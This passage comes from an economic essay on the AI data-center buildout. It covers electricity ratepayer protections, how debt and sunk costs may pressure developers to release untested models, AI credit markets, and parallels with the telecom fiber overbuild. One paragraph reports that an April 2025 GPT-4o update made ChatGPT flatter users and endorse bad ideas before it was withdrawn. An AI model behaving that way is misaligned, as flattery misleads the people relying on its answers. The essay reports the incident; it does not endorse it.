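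Data center developers have also signed a federal Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which they commit to shield households from higher electricity prices. The protections differ in how much risk they take off households:

| Protection | Effect on households' risk |
|---|---|
| Repayment of construction costs after a cancellation | Moves it to the developer until service starts |
| Minimum payments and exit fees | Move it for the length of the contract, then return the rest |
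| Collateral | Moves it, up to the amount the utility holds |
| Permanent right to cut power at peak times | Reduces it, because the utility builds less |
| Temporary right to cut power | Delays it until the utility builds |
| On-site generation | Moves the cost of the plant, but not of any backup |
| FERC's proposed cost agreements | Would move the cost of transmission upgrades |
| Voluntary pledge | Depends on the companies keeping their word |

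### Two earlier overbuilds

In the early 1970s, planners in the Pacific Northwest expected electricity demand to keep growing by about 7% a year, doubling every decade. The Washington Public Power Supply System, an organization of public utilities, set out to build five nuclear plants. Demand grew much more slowly, and the estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to $24 billion. The organization canceled two of the plants in January 1982 and finished only one of the five.

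Eighty-eight utilities had promised to pay for the two canceled plants whether or not they ever produced electricity. In June 1983, Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to make that promise. The organization soon defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, at the time the largest municipal default in American history, and the bondholders lost much of their money. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, had backed most of the debt on the other three plants, so its customers kept paying for all three, though two of them never opened.

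Private power companies bore most of the losses from the next overbuild. Between about 1999 and 2003, they led a boom that added well over 150 GW of gas-fired capacity, equal to about a fifth of total US generating capacity when it began. Some of the optimism came from expectations that computing would need much more electricity. A 1999 article in *Forbes* suggested that the digital economy could use half of all American electricity within a decade. In 2018, data centers, which are only one part of that economy, used 1.9% of the country's electricity.

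Demand fell short of what the builders expected, and gas prices more than doubled. In 2005, efficient combined-cycle gas plants produced only about 35% of their maximum output. NRG Energy and Mirant went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005 with about $22 billion of debt. Unlike the single investor in *AI for AI*, these companies were competing, and none of them had to consider how much its new plants reduced the others' revenue.

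Households largely escaped the losses on the gas plants because shareholders and lenders had taken the risk. In the Northwest, who paid depended on which promises the courts enforced. A regulator relying on a developer's 12-year contract should therefore check who would pay if the developer went bankrupt, and hold enough collateral to cover any shortfall.

### When surplus power is useful

The gas plants were eventually put to use. Shale drilling made gas cheap, utilities closed coal plants, and by 2015 combined-cycle plants were running at about 56% of full output. Unlike an AI chip, a power plant can go ten years without enough demand and still have most of its useful life ahead. Factories, electric cars and heat pumps can use electricity that AI companies don't need, as long as power lines reach them.

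Whether households gain from a surplus depends on who guaranteed the plants' costs. In the Texas model, if the initial 8 GW of data centers vanished and supply stayed the same, the price would fall from $30 to about $24 per MWh. Customers would keep the saving if private companies owned the plants, but would give much of it back through other charges if customers had guaranteed the plants' costs.

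Cheap power alone would not bring AI companies back. A data center with 1 GW of computing equipment draws about 1.2 GW in total. At wholesale prices of $30 to $49 per MWh, that power would cost $315 million to $515 million a year, only 4% to 6% of Epoch AI's estimate of the data center's yearly cost. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models AI developers and clean power together and finds that energy costs limit AI growth mainly when the value of better models rises more slowly than the energy they need. In that case, extra power supply could create some of its own demand.

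Building too little is also expensive. Without new supply, prices in the Texas model double in ten years. If customers other than data centers use 50 GW on average, every $10 increase in the price per MWh costs them about $4.4 billion a year. If a 1 GW gas plant costs $2 billion and its owner recovers the money over 30 years at 8%, the plant's capital cost is about $178 million a year, so $4.4 billion would cover a year of capital costs for about 25 GW of idle plants. Some of the higher price is a gain for owners of existing plants, so the loss to society is smaller than $4.4 billion, but households still pay the higher price.

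New data centers may have lowered electricity bills recently. One study that *AI for AI* cites found that real electricity prices fell from 2019 to 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest. Another estimated that data centers modestly reduced household rates between 2015 and 2024 by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Most grids had spare capacity in those years, and according to the second study, shortages could reverse the effect.

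A modest surplus of power plants is a reasonable risk in a region where other demand is growing, because other customers will probably use the electricity. A line or substation that serves a single remote data center campus has no other use, so the campus owner should have to guarantee its full cost until the utility has recovered it.

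## Sunk costs, debt and the pressure to deploy

Once a data center has its chips and power, every idle hour costs its owner money. If models turn out less reliable than the owner hoped, the owner may be tempted to sell work the models cannot yet do well. Money already spent could create this temptation in three different ways.

| Mechanism | Why it encourages deployment | Present if the company paid in cash? | Present if the company got the campus for free? |
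|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | An installed chip costs little to run | Yes | Yes |
| Debt | Lenders bear part of any loss, and payments fall due on fixed dates | No | No |
| Sunk-cost behavior | People persist because they have already paid | Yes | No |

Sunk-cost behavior is a mistake from the company's own point of view, but using spare capacity makes sense for the company as a whole, and gambling with borrowed money can make sense for its shareholders.

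### Using what is already there

An H100 chip costs about 40 cents an hour to run. Its purchase price adds about $1.09 for each hour of use if it lasts six years and is busy 70% of the time. Buying H100s for a product that earns $1.00 an hour per chip would lose money, but an owner with idle H100s gains 60 cents an hour per chip by running the product on them.

This alone doesn't make careless use more attractive. The customer in the earlier example pays $2 a task and stops checking when the error rate falls below 3.3%. If a glut of chips cuts the price to 30 cents, that cutoff stays the same, because the customer saves $1.70 a task whether or not they check. The only change is that checked AI becomes worth using at error rates up to 69% instead of 66%.

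The harm comes when other people pay for the errors. If the $1.00 product gives callers bad advice that costs them an average of $2 an hour and the owner never has to compensate them, the owner still gains its 60 cents.

### Gambling with lenders' money

Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and lenders bear any loss beyond that. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed that shareholders of an indebted company may therefore prefer a risky project even if it makes the company less valuable overall.

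Suppose an AI developer owes $80 billion and has a new agent that may be unsafe. If it tests the agent for another six months, the company will be worth $100 billion. If it releases the agent now, there is a 60% chance that the company will be worth $130 billion and a 40% chance that an accident will leave it worth $30 billion.

| Choice | Average value of the company | Lenders' share | Shareholders' share |
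|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | $100 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| Release now | $90 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |

In this example, shareholders gain $10 billion if the company releases the agent early, and lenders lose $20 billion. Shareholders would prefer to test the agent first if the company had no debt, but they prefer early release once it owes more than $55 billion.

Lenders can anticipate this, so they charge more interest or restrict what the borrower may do. Jensen and Meckling point out that the owners therefore pay for the temptation when they borrow. Loan agreements can forbid a company to sell its servers, as CoreWeave's do, but it would be hard to specify how long a developer must test a model.

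Fixed payments also put pressure on developers to earn revenue quickly. Suppose a developer has $4 billion in cash and a $10 billion lease payment due in December. An untested product would bring in $7 billion by then, while a tested one would bring in $12 billion next spring. The developer should wait if it can borrow the $6 billion it lacks. If nobody will lend, it has to release the untested product or default, so this pressure is greatest when credit is tight.

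Debt can also make companies compete harder. James Brander and Tracy Lewis modeled this with two rivals in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986). To see why it happens, suppose one of them sells q billion tasks at a price of $20 − q in a good year and $10 − q in a bad one, with equal chances, and each task costs $4. It earns the most on average, $30.25 billion, by selling 5.5 billion tasks. If it owes $20 billion, its shareholders get nothing in a bad year however many tasks it sells, so they care only about the good year and prefer to sell 8 billion. Average profit falls to $24 billion, but the shareholders' average share rises from $18.9 billion to $22 billion. A rival that expects this will sell less, which gives the indebted company a further advantage.

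Real companies don't always behave this way. In *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (1995), Judith Chevalier found that American supermarket chains competed less aggressively after borrowing heavily to finance buyouts.

The leading AI developers also have enough cash to survive the next year without gambling. Even before its stock market listing, Anthropic held nearly twice what it owes for computing in the twelve months after September, and OpenAI holds almost three times what it expects to burn this year. The most strained borrowers are companies such as CoreWeave, which rent out chips and do not decide when a model is ready. Developers' incentives could change if their revenue stalls while their payments keep growing.

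### Persisting because of money already spent

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested sunk-cost behavior in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They randomly assigned sixty people buying theater season tickets to pay the full $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to an average of 4.1 of the five plays, compared with 3.3 in each discounted group. Everyone held the same ticket, so the price they had paid should not have affected their attendance. The difference faded in the second half of the season.

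Other field experiments have found no such effect. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold a water purifier to households in Zambia and gave some of them a surprise discount after they had agreed to buy. *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010) reports that households that paid more did not use the purifier more.

Werner De Bondt and Anil Makhija studied large investments in American nuclear plants in *Throwing Good Money After Bad?* (1988). As construction costs rose sharply in the 1970s and 1980s, state regulators reviewed whether utilities had managed the projects prudently. They refused to let many utilities recover all their costs, often for reasons that fit the sunk-cost explanation. But the regulators were judging with hindsight, and utilities could have had a rational reason to continue, because in many states it was easier to charge customers for a finished plant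 than for an abandoned one.

Marius Guenzel's *In Too Deep* (2025) has a stronger design. In some mergers, the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares. If it promises 100 million shares at $50, the deal costs $5 billion, but a general market rise that lifts the shares to $55 before closing raises the cost to $5.5 billion. Neither company controls these market movements, so Guenzel used them to compare buyers that happened to pay more with those that happened to pay less. Buyers at the 75th percentile of these cost changes were 8–9% less likely to sell the acquired business later than buyers at the 25th. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who made the deal was still in charge.

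Several executives who committed to the largest AI buildouts, including Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, still run their companies. However, Guenzel measured whether companies kept a business, not whether they sold faulty products. The study therefore gives more reason to expect that executives will be slow to close a disappointing data center campus than that they will release a model too early.

### How the buildout came to rely on debt

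As their cash surpluses shrank, hyperscalers and their suppliers turned to bonds, leases and private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks). *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) reports that private credit loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion by January 2026, and that their share of all private credit had risen from less than 1% to almost 8%.

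Lenders charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate and other borrowers 6.1 points. They apparently considered AI loans about as risky as other private credit, while share prices implied exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders were underestimating the risks or shareholders were overestimating the returns.

Borrowing then accelerated. The Federal Reserve found that by October this year, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). This debt made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

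The Fed also found that seven large technology companies had more than $3 trillion of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. The European Central Bank (ECB) put such commitments at more than $4 trillion for a group that also includes Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. Under American accounting rules, a company does not record a lease as a liability until it can use the building or equipment.

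Neither total shows how much the companies would lose in a slump. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's figure from company filings and got $3.18 trillion. Purchase and supply contracts made up $1.93 trillion and future leases $1.14 trillion. Only $115 billion, about 4%, was guarantees for other companies. In August, after the period covered, Nvidia added a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, which nearly doubled the guarantees. Most of the total is therefore money the seven companies have promised to pay for their own capacity, whether or not anyone else fails. Those promises add more to the pressure to deploy than the guarantees do, because a company has to find the money for them every year.

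### Who would bear the losses

Anthropic's chip financing shows which lenders would bear a loss first. Epoch AI describes a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Investors committed $34.5 billion in debt. Senior lenders provide $30 billion, and junior lenders provide the other $4.5 billion at 8.5% interest. The junior lenders are repaid only after the senior lenders.

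Broadcom profits when more of these chips are deployed. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It must then cover the senior lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion. The table shows who would lose money if Anthropic defaulted with the full amount outstanding and the equipment had to be sold.

| Sale price of the equipment | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
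|---|---|---|---|
| $34.5 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $32 billion | $0 | $0 | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The amount at risk would usually be smaller, because the lenders pay out the loans in stages and Anthropic's lease payments reduce the debt. Developers are using about $15.2 billion of debt to build five data centers for Anthropic, with similar support from Google.

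These guarantees make borrowing cheaper but weaken one check on the borrower. A senior lender has little reason to ask how carefully Anthropic tests its models if Broadcom will cover nearly all the loss. Broadcom has more reason to ask, but it also earns more if Anthropic expands quickly.

Across the industry, the Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of developers' debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds, utilities and related borrowers. Much of that exposure would survive an AI slump, since repayment of a loan to Microsoft or a utility doesn't depend on AI alone. According to Columbia Business School, Van Nieuwerburgh argues that these financing arrangements redistribute risk without reducing it. The Bank of England's *Financial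 Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge, so lenders can't easily tell whether a company will be able to pay its debts.

### Lenders become more cautious

Investors began to demand higher yields in the second half of 2026. CoreWeave issued bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October the yield had risen to about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). If CoreWeave refinanced all of its $35.6 billion of debt at 15% rather than 9.675%, it would pay about $1.9 billion more a year in interest. The immediate increase would be smaller, because the rate on existing bonds doesn't change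 and lenders charge less for loans backed by collateral.

CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents their capacity to customers for shorter periods, so it has to keep finding customers to cover its rent. In October, bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would miss payments, a view its chief executive called irrational. Worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. SB Energy, SoftBank's data center developer, needs $174 billion to deliver what it has promised customers, mostly OpenAI, and has put its stock market listing on hold. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) collects these reports.

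Developers sold all four high-yield data center bonds issued since July below face value, compared with three of ten in the previous twelve months, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese account of reporting by *The Information*. One of the four was for a campus that Meta will use, so a strong tenant was no longer enough to satisfy investors. Three banks that had helped finance Stargate and other Oracle projects also became more selective. Lenders were cautious partly because Oracle had cited delayed power supply at a New Mexico site to try to postpone or escape its obligations there.

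Credit has become more expensive but is still available. In late October, the cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX rose to levels more typical of much weaker borrowers, yet large technology companies still raised tens of billions of dollars that week, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). At the time of the report, no developer had been forced to withdraw a major deal.

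Tighter credit reduces the pressure to deploy in some cases and increases it in others. It stops some weak projects before they leave anyone with debts and idle chips. But it also makes it harder for companies that have already borrowed to postpone their payments, so they need revenue sooner.

### Whether financial pressure has affected releases

No public evidence isolates the effect of debt on when AI companies release their models. Companies have released models too early, but competition and ordinary mistakes can explain the known cases.

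In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model seemed slightly off, but that it went ahead because its standard evaluations and user trials looked good. OpenAI thus attributed the release to a misjudgment of the evidence and did not mention money. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and linked this to pressure to keep up with competitors. Both events came before AI borrowing reached its present scale.

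Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 are weak evidence too. Anthropic blamed bugs, and it had too little computing capacity at the time, so it was not trying to fill idle chips.

Even companies without debt would have a reason to deploy unreliable systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of checking it, companies find it profitable to deploy systems that nobody has properly checked, while other people bear part of the risk.

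Studies of other industries suggest that money troubles can reduce quality. In *Running on Empty?* (2011), David Matsa used data collected for the American consumer price index to see how often supermarkets ran out of products. Chains that took on heavy debt ran out more often, apparently because they were saving cash to pay their lenders. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers.

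A similar study of AI would compare how long developers test their models, and how often the models fail in use, before and after large payments fall due. It would have to separate the effect of those payments from the effect of rivals' releases, which would be difficult with only a handful of large developers. Until someone does this, the claim that debt is causing unsafe releases is plausible but unproven.

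### What holds companies back

An owner with spare chips can rent them out, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1, instead of using them for an unreliable product. When an H100 rents for $2.75 an hour, a risky product has to earn more than that to be worth running, not just more than the 40 cents an hour it costs to run the chip. But if models disappoint customers everywhere and the rent falls to $1.00, the product needs to earn only a little over $1.00. The option to rent therefore does least to discourage risky deployment when companies are most likely to be short of money.

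Developers can also use spare chips for research, which might make the next model more reliable. But research rarely brings in cash before the next lease payment, so it helps a company with reserves more than one close to default.

Failures can also drive away customers. An accident that cut Anthropic's $81 billion revenue run rate by a tenth for a year would cost it $8.1 billion in sales. A hurried release that adds $1 billion in sales would therefore reduce expected sales if it carried more than about a 12% chance of such an accident. A new company with few customers would be risking far fewer sales.

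Legal liability works in a similar way, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If an accident caused $500 billion of harm and the developer was worth $100 billion, the victims would bear most of the loss. Debt makes this worse because some lenders may have the right to be paid from the company's assets before the victims.

### How fast society should want deployment

Even a company that makes no mistakes can release a system earlier than is best for society, because it does not bear all the harm the system causes. How slowly society should proceed depends partly on how people learn about that harm.

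*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful. Many sectors can adopt it, and some cannot return to the old technology if it proves harmful. The key assumption is that society learns about the danger over time, however widely it uses the technology. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly.

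Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) because he assumes that society learns about AI's harms only by using it. Faster adoption can then be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if society can reverse the adoption after finding one.

An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose full use of a technology would bring $100 billion of benefits a year for ten years if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, in which case full use would cause $6,000 billion of irreversible harm. Society will know the answer in a year, either automatically or only if it uses the technology during that year. Limiting use to 5% in the first year limits the harm to 5% as well. In billions of dollars, and ignoring interest, the plans are worth on average

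| Plan | If the answer comes with time | If the answer comes only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully now | 300 | 300 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 810 | 210 |
| Use it at 5% for a year, then decide | 785 | 785 |

Waiting is the best plan if any harm would become clear with time, but the worst if it would become clear only through use. The small trial does well in both cases. Even if it took half of full use to reveal the harm, the trial would be worth $555 billion, more than full adoption now.

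Being able to reverse adoption matters just as much. If society could stop after a year and limit the harm from full adoption to $600 billion, adopting fully now would be worth $840 billion, more than either of the other plans.

Research and small tests can reveal common errors in AI models, but some rare failures may appear only in wide use. This favors starting where people can check the work and undo mistakes, then expanding as evidence accumulates. A limited deployment can reveal many problems with much less risk than using models everywhere at once.

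Debt weakens the argument for learning through use, because that argument depends on people reporting harm and acting on it. A developer with large debt payments due needs the revenue it would lose by withdrawing a product, so it has a reason to play down early signs of trouble. A regulator that relies on this kind of learning should require companies to report serious failures, and should have the power to stop a deployment without the developer's agreement.

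## What the telecom fiber overbuild shows

American telecom companies faced many of the same choices in the late 1990s. They raced to lay long-distance fiber-optic cable before anyone knew how much internet traffic there would be. They borrowed much of the money and could not get back what they spent digging trenches. By 2002, most of the new fiber was dark, meaning it carried no traffic, and many of its owners were bankrupt.

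### A boom built on a traffic forecast

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local and long-distance phone companies enter each other's markets and made it easier for new companies to compete with both. Meanwhile, the web was spreading, and new equipment could send many colors of light down one fiber, each carrying its own data. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue that the boom makes sense only in light of these changes in law and technology, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. US companies invested more than $500 billion in telecom networks in the five years after the act. Gerena reports that so many companies dug trenches alongside one another in Washington, D.C., that the mayor imposed a moratorium.

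The most influential forecast was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) describes an industry report that traced the claim to a February 1997 press release from the phone company WorldCom. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in April 1998. Traffic had grown about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, but then only doubled each year.

In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko used simple arithmetic to show that internet traffic could not have doubled every three months, as claimed, from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. At that rate, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Even with 500 million people online, each would have been using about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

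In 2010, Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed at the time. Those who had worked at large carriers were already convinced by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but they didn't say so publicly. Some didn't want to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders, and one carrier feared that people would think it was losing market share. The claim also helped engineers win larger budgets.

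Builders also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network, although the internet used only a tenth of the network's bandwidth at the end of 1997. The table shows how much bandwidth customers would need four years later, based on growth rates in Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*.

| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Bandwidth at the end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
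|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold.

### How much of the fiber was dark

Over the same four years, carriers laid enough cable to increase the length of long-distance fiber fivefold, and better equipment increased the capacity of each fiber about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, 125 times as much as demand. But if WorldCom's claim had been true, the carriers would have built only a fifth of the capacity they needed.

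People still quote very different figures for how much of the fiber was in use, partly because the figures measure different things. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, clarifies several of them.

| What analysts measured | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Fiber that was lit, according to Merrill Lynch in 2001 | 35% |
| Active capacity in use on average, according to Merrill Lynch in 2001 | 3% |
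| The same, counting backup capacity differently, in 2002 | 10.7% |
| Fibers carrying traffic, according to TeleGeography | 10% |
| Channels in use on those fibers, according to TeleGeography | 10% |

TeleGeography's two figures imply that carriers were using about 1% of what the fiber could have carried. Not all of the unused capacity was waste. Even a well-planned network has plenty of it, because carriers build for the busiest moments, and average use had historically been only about 15%.

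Laying spare fiber was also cheap. Most of the cost of a route is the right of way and the digging, so it made sense to put hundreds of strands in each trench. According to Light Reading's *Solution for the Fiber Glut*, lighting a fiber costs 10 to 20 times as much as the fiber. Unlit, or dark, fiber was therefore a real option, because the carrier paid a little extra at the start and could add the expensive equipment when traffic arrived. The costly mistakes were digging too many trenches and lighting too many competing networks.

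### Prices, debt and bankruptcies

Prices collapsed once the networks competed for the same customers. Light Reading cites a TeleGeography study that found prices on long-distance routes fell by an average of 70% in two years. The price of a one-year lease on one kind of line between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in early 2000 to $200,000 in early 2002. The price of a ten-year contract for another kind of line fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001, Deseret News reported.

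Carriers that had borrowed against the old prices could not pay their debts. 360networks, Global Crossing, Williams Communications and McLeodUSA went bankrupt, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Worldwide, the telecom industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt, its shares lost $4 trillion in value, and its investment fell by half, according to Noam (2006). These totals also include mobile networks and other businesses, so only part of the damage came from long-distance fiber.

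A company could forecast traffic well and still be hurt by its rivals. Global Crossing based its plan for a transatlantic cable on traffic doubling every year, which was about right. But it expected competitors to have trouble getting undersea cable, ships and permits. The competitors got all three, and many of them believed the much higher traffic forecasts.

### Whether companies built too many networks

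The United States had 19 national fiber networks by 2001, but Hogendorn (2004) found in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* that many consisted largely of routes their owners had leased or swapped rather than built. A carrier could buy the right to use another carrier's fiber or ducts, usually for 20 years, and count those miles as part of its own network.

| | 1996 | 2001 | Change |
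|---|---|---|---|
| Route miles that carriers advertised | 104,444 | 396,125 | +279% |
| Route miles that carriers owned | 100,943 | 210,516 | +109% |
| US telecom revenue, in 1995 dollars | $206 billion | $261 billion | +27% |

The market in 2001 was as competitive as one with about 15 equal companies when measured by advertised miles, but closer to eight when measured by owned miles. Hogendorn also found signs of preemption in total miles, but much weaker evidence of it in owned miles. The paper concludes that only the sharing was excessive and that carriers built new routes at a more moderate pace.

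Carriers could easily give up leased routes. EPIK, for example, shrank from 11,500 miles to 1,244 in a year. By contrast, bankrupt nineteenth-century American railroads usually emerged from bankruptcy with less debt and kept competing, because their tracks had no other use.

Hogendorn's conclusion is too generous to the builders. Carriers doubled the routes they owned while industry revenue grew by about a quarter. Route miles also exclude the number of strands and the equipment attached to them, so they don't reflect most of the 500-fold growth in capacity. The study's most useful finding is that companies can create too much competition without building much. Each carrier earned money by leasing a route to a rival, but the rival then helped push down prices for everyone.

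### How a crash can follow from reasonable decisions

Telecom could have crashed even if its investors had acted sensibly. *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (Barbarino and Jovanovic, 2004) models an industry whose companies know what customers will pay but not how many customers there are. As long as all the industry's capacity sells, companies know only that the market is at least that large. They keep adding capacity until it exceeds demand. The price then collapses, and the new capacity becomes nearly worthless.

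Let k be today's capacity, n the amount companies add, and k′ = k + n next year's capacity. Companies invest until

C(n) = βv′ × (k/k′)^ρ

C(n) is the cost of a unit of capacity, which rises when the industry orders more at once. A unit is worth v′ next year if the market has not crashed, and β discounts that value to today. The last term is the chance that the market is large enough for the new capacity. It reflects a belief that most new markets are small but a few are enormous, and ρ describes how quickly the chance of finding more customers declines.

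The table uses the paper's telecom estimates, with ρ at 0.57 and β at 0.9. The last column assumes the yearly risk stays the same from then on.

| Existing capacity | Capacity added | Chance of a crash | Value of a unit that earns $1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5.3% | $6.80 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.7% | $8.00 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.1% | $9.10 |

Each successful expansion is evidence that the market is large, so the next expansion of the same size looks safer. Share prices therefore rise even though each unit earns no more than before. After the crash, the rise looks like a bubble, even though investors made good use of the information they had.

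Barbarino and Jovanovic conclude that telecom capacity grew too slowly, because each company ignored how much the others learned about the size of the market from what it built. In *The AI investment race*, companies instead build too much because they don't count the business they take from rivals. Both effects can exist in the same industry, so neither model alone can show whether an industry is building too much.

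The model explains the rise in telecom shares better than it explains the excess fiber. It assumes that all existing capacity is in use until the final expansion, so the industry can overbuild by no more than one year's construction. But carriers kept laying fiber while most of their strands were unused, even though they could have measured their own traffic. Barbarino and Jovanovic used sales to represent capacity when they fitted the model, so they could not tell from their data how much fiber was idle.

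### Fraud, supplier loans and mania

Other accounts put more blame on the people involved. Odlyzko attributes the crash to business plans written in willful disregard of real demand. *Irrational Exuberance*, in strategy+business, blames myths about demand, bad forecasts and financing traps. Sidak examines whether WorldCom's fraud and false statements were part of a strategy to harm its rivals.

Equipment suppliers added to the boom by lending carriers money to buy their products. By 2000, the equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of such financing. When customers failed, Lucent lost sales and loans. Some carriers also swapped capacity and recorded the swaps as revenue. One of them, Qwest, later had to restate its accounts.

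Fraud probably made the boom larger, but it cannot fully explain it. Telecom shares started falling in 2000, two years before WorldCom admitted its accounts were false, and companies that reported honestly also overbuilt. Real uncertainty explains why investors were willing to pay for some expansion. The false traffic claim, easy credit and competition better explain why carriers kept building after they had more fiber than they could use.

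### Who got the cheap fiber

The networks survived under new owners, who paid very little for them. Global Crossing reported about $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002. The next year, a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued all the shares at about $400 million. In 2005, an Indian carrier paid $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the American company Tyco more than $2 billion.

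Some of these assets recovered. Level 3, another fiber company, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion, including its debt. Metromedia Fiber Network went bankrupt in 2002, later changed its name to AboveNet, and was sold for about $2.2 billion in 2012. The original investors gained little from this because most had already lost their stakes.

If demand doubled every year, it would take seven years to catch up with a 125-fold excess of capacity, and if it grew 50% a year, about twelve. Some of the fiber seems never to have carried traffic, because better fiber replaced it first. But carriers had often buried several ducts and filled only one, so they could pull new cable through the empty ducts without digging again.

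Users gained from the lower prices, but much of their gain was the carriers' loss. Suppose a company leases one line at $1.8 million a year and would lease four at $200,000 each. When the price falls to $200,000, the company saves $1.6 million a year on its first line, and the carrier loses the same amount. Society gains only from the three additional lines. If the company's demand falls at a constant rate as the price rises, those lines are worth about $3 million a year to it, and they cost the carrier almost nothing if they are already lit.

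People did not immediately use much more long-distance capacity when it became cheap. When the Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its crowded link to the United States in December 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its usual trend. Most homes and offices still had slow local connections. The largest gains probably came later, when faster local connections let people watch video online, and some of those gains would have come without the overbuild. We therefore can't say with confidence that users gained more than investors lost.

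Britain's railway mania of the 1840s had a similar result. Parliament authorized more than 9,000 miles of new line between 1844 and 1847, but companies never built about a third of it. Investors often paid only a deposit for their shares and owed the rest as construction continued, so they had to find more money just as prices were falling. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. By then Britain had more than 6,000 miles of railway, about three times as much as in 1843, and people used much of it for over a century.

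### How AI differs from fiber

| | Fiber around 2000 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life | 25 to 30 years by design | About six years for chips, decades for buildings |
| Use when new | Mostly dark | Chips are scarce and rents have risen |
| Source of funds | Largely debt, including loans from suppliers | Hyperscalers' cash, and increasingly debt and leases |
| Main unknown | How much traffic there would be | Which work customers will trust models to do |
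| Gains in efficiency | New equipment multiplied the capacity of old fiber | Software makes old chips more useful, while newer chips compete with them |

An AI glut could be more wasteful than the fiber glut because AI chips have a shorter useful life. A carrier could leave a fiber strand dark for ten years and still use it, or at least reuse the duct, but an AI chip would lose most of its value in that time. Carriers also left only the cheap fiber idle and delayed buying the expensive equipment needed to light it, whereas computing equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI campus.

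AI companies can better afford a mistake than the fiber builders could. Many of the fiber builders were new companies with few other sources of income, while Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have large profits from older businesses. However, Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five American hyperscalers' capital expenditure will exceed their combined operating cash flow this year for the first time. Companies such as CoreWeave, which borrow to build and depend on a few customers, already look more like the new fiber companies.

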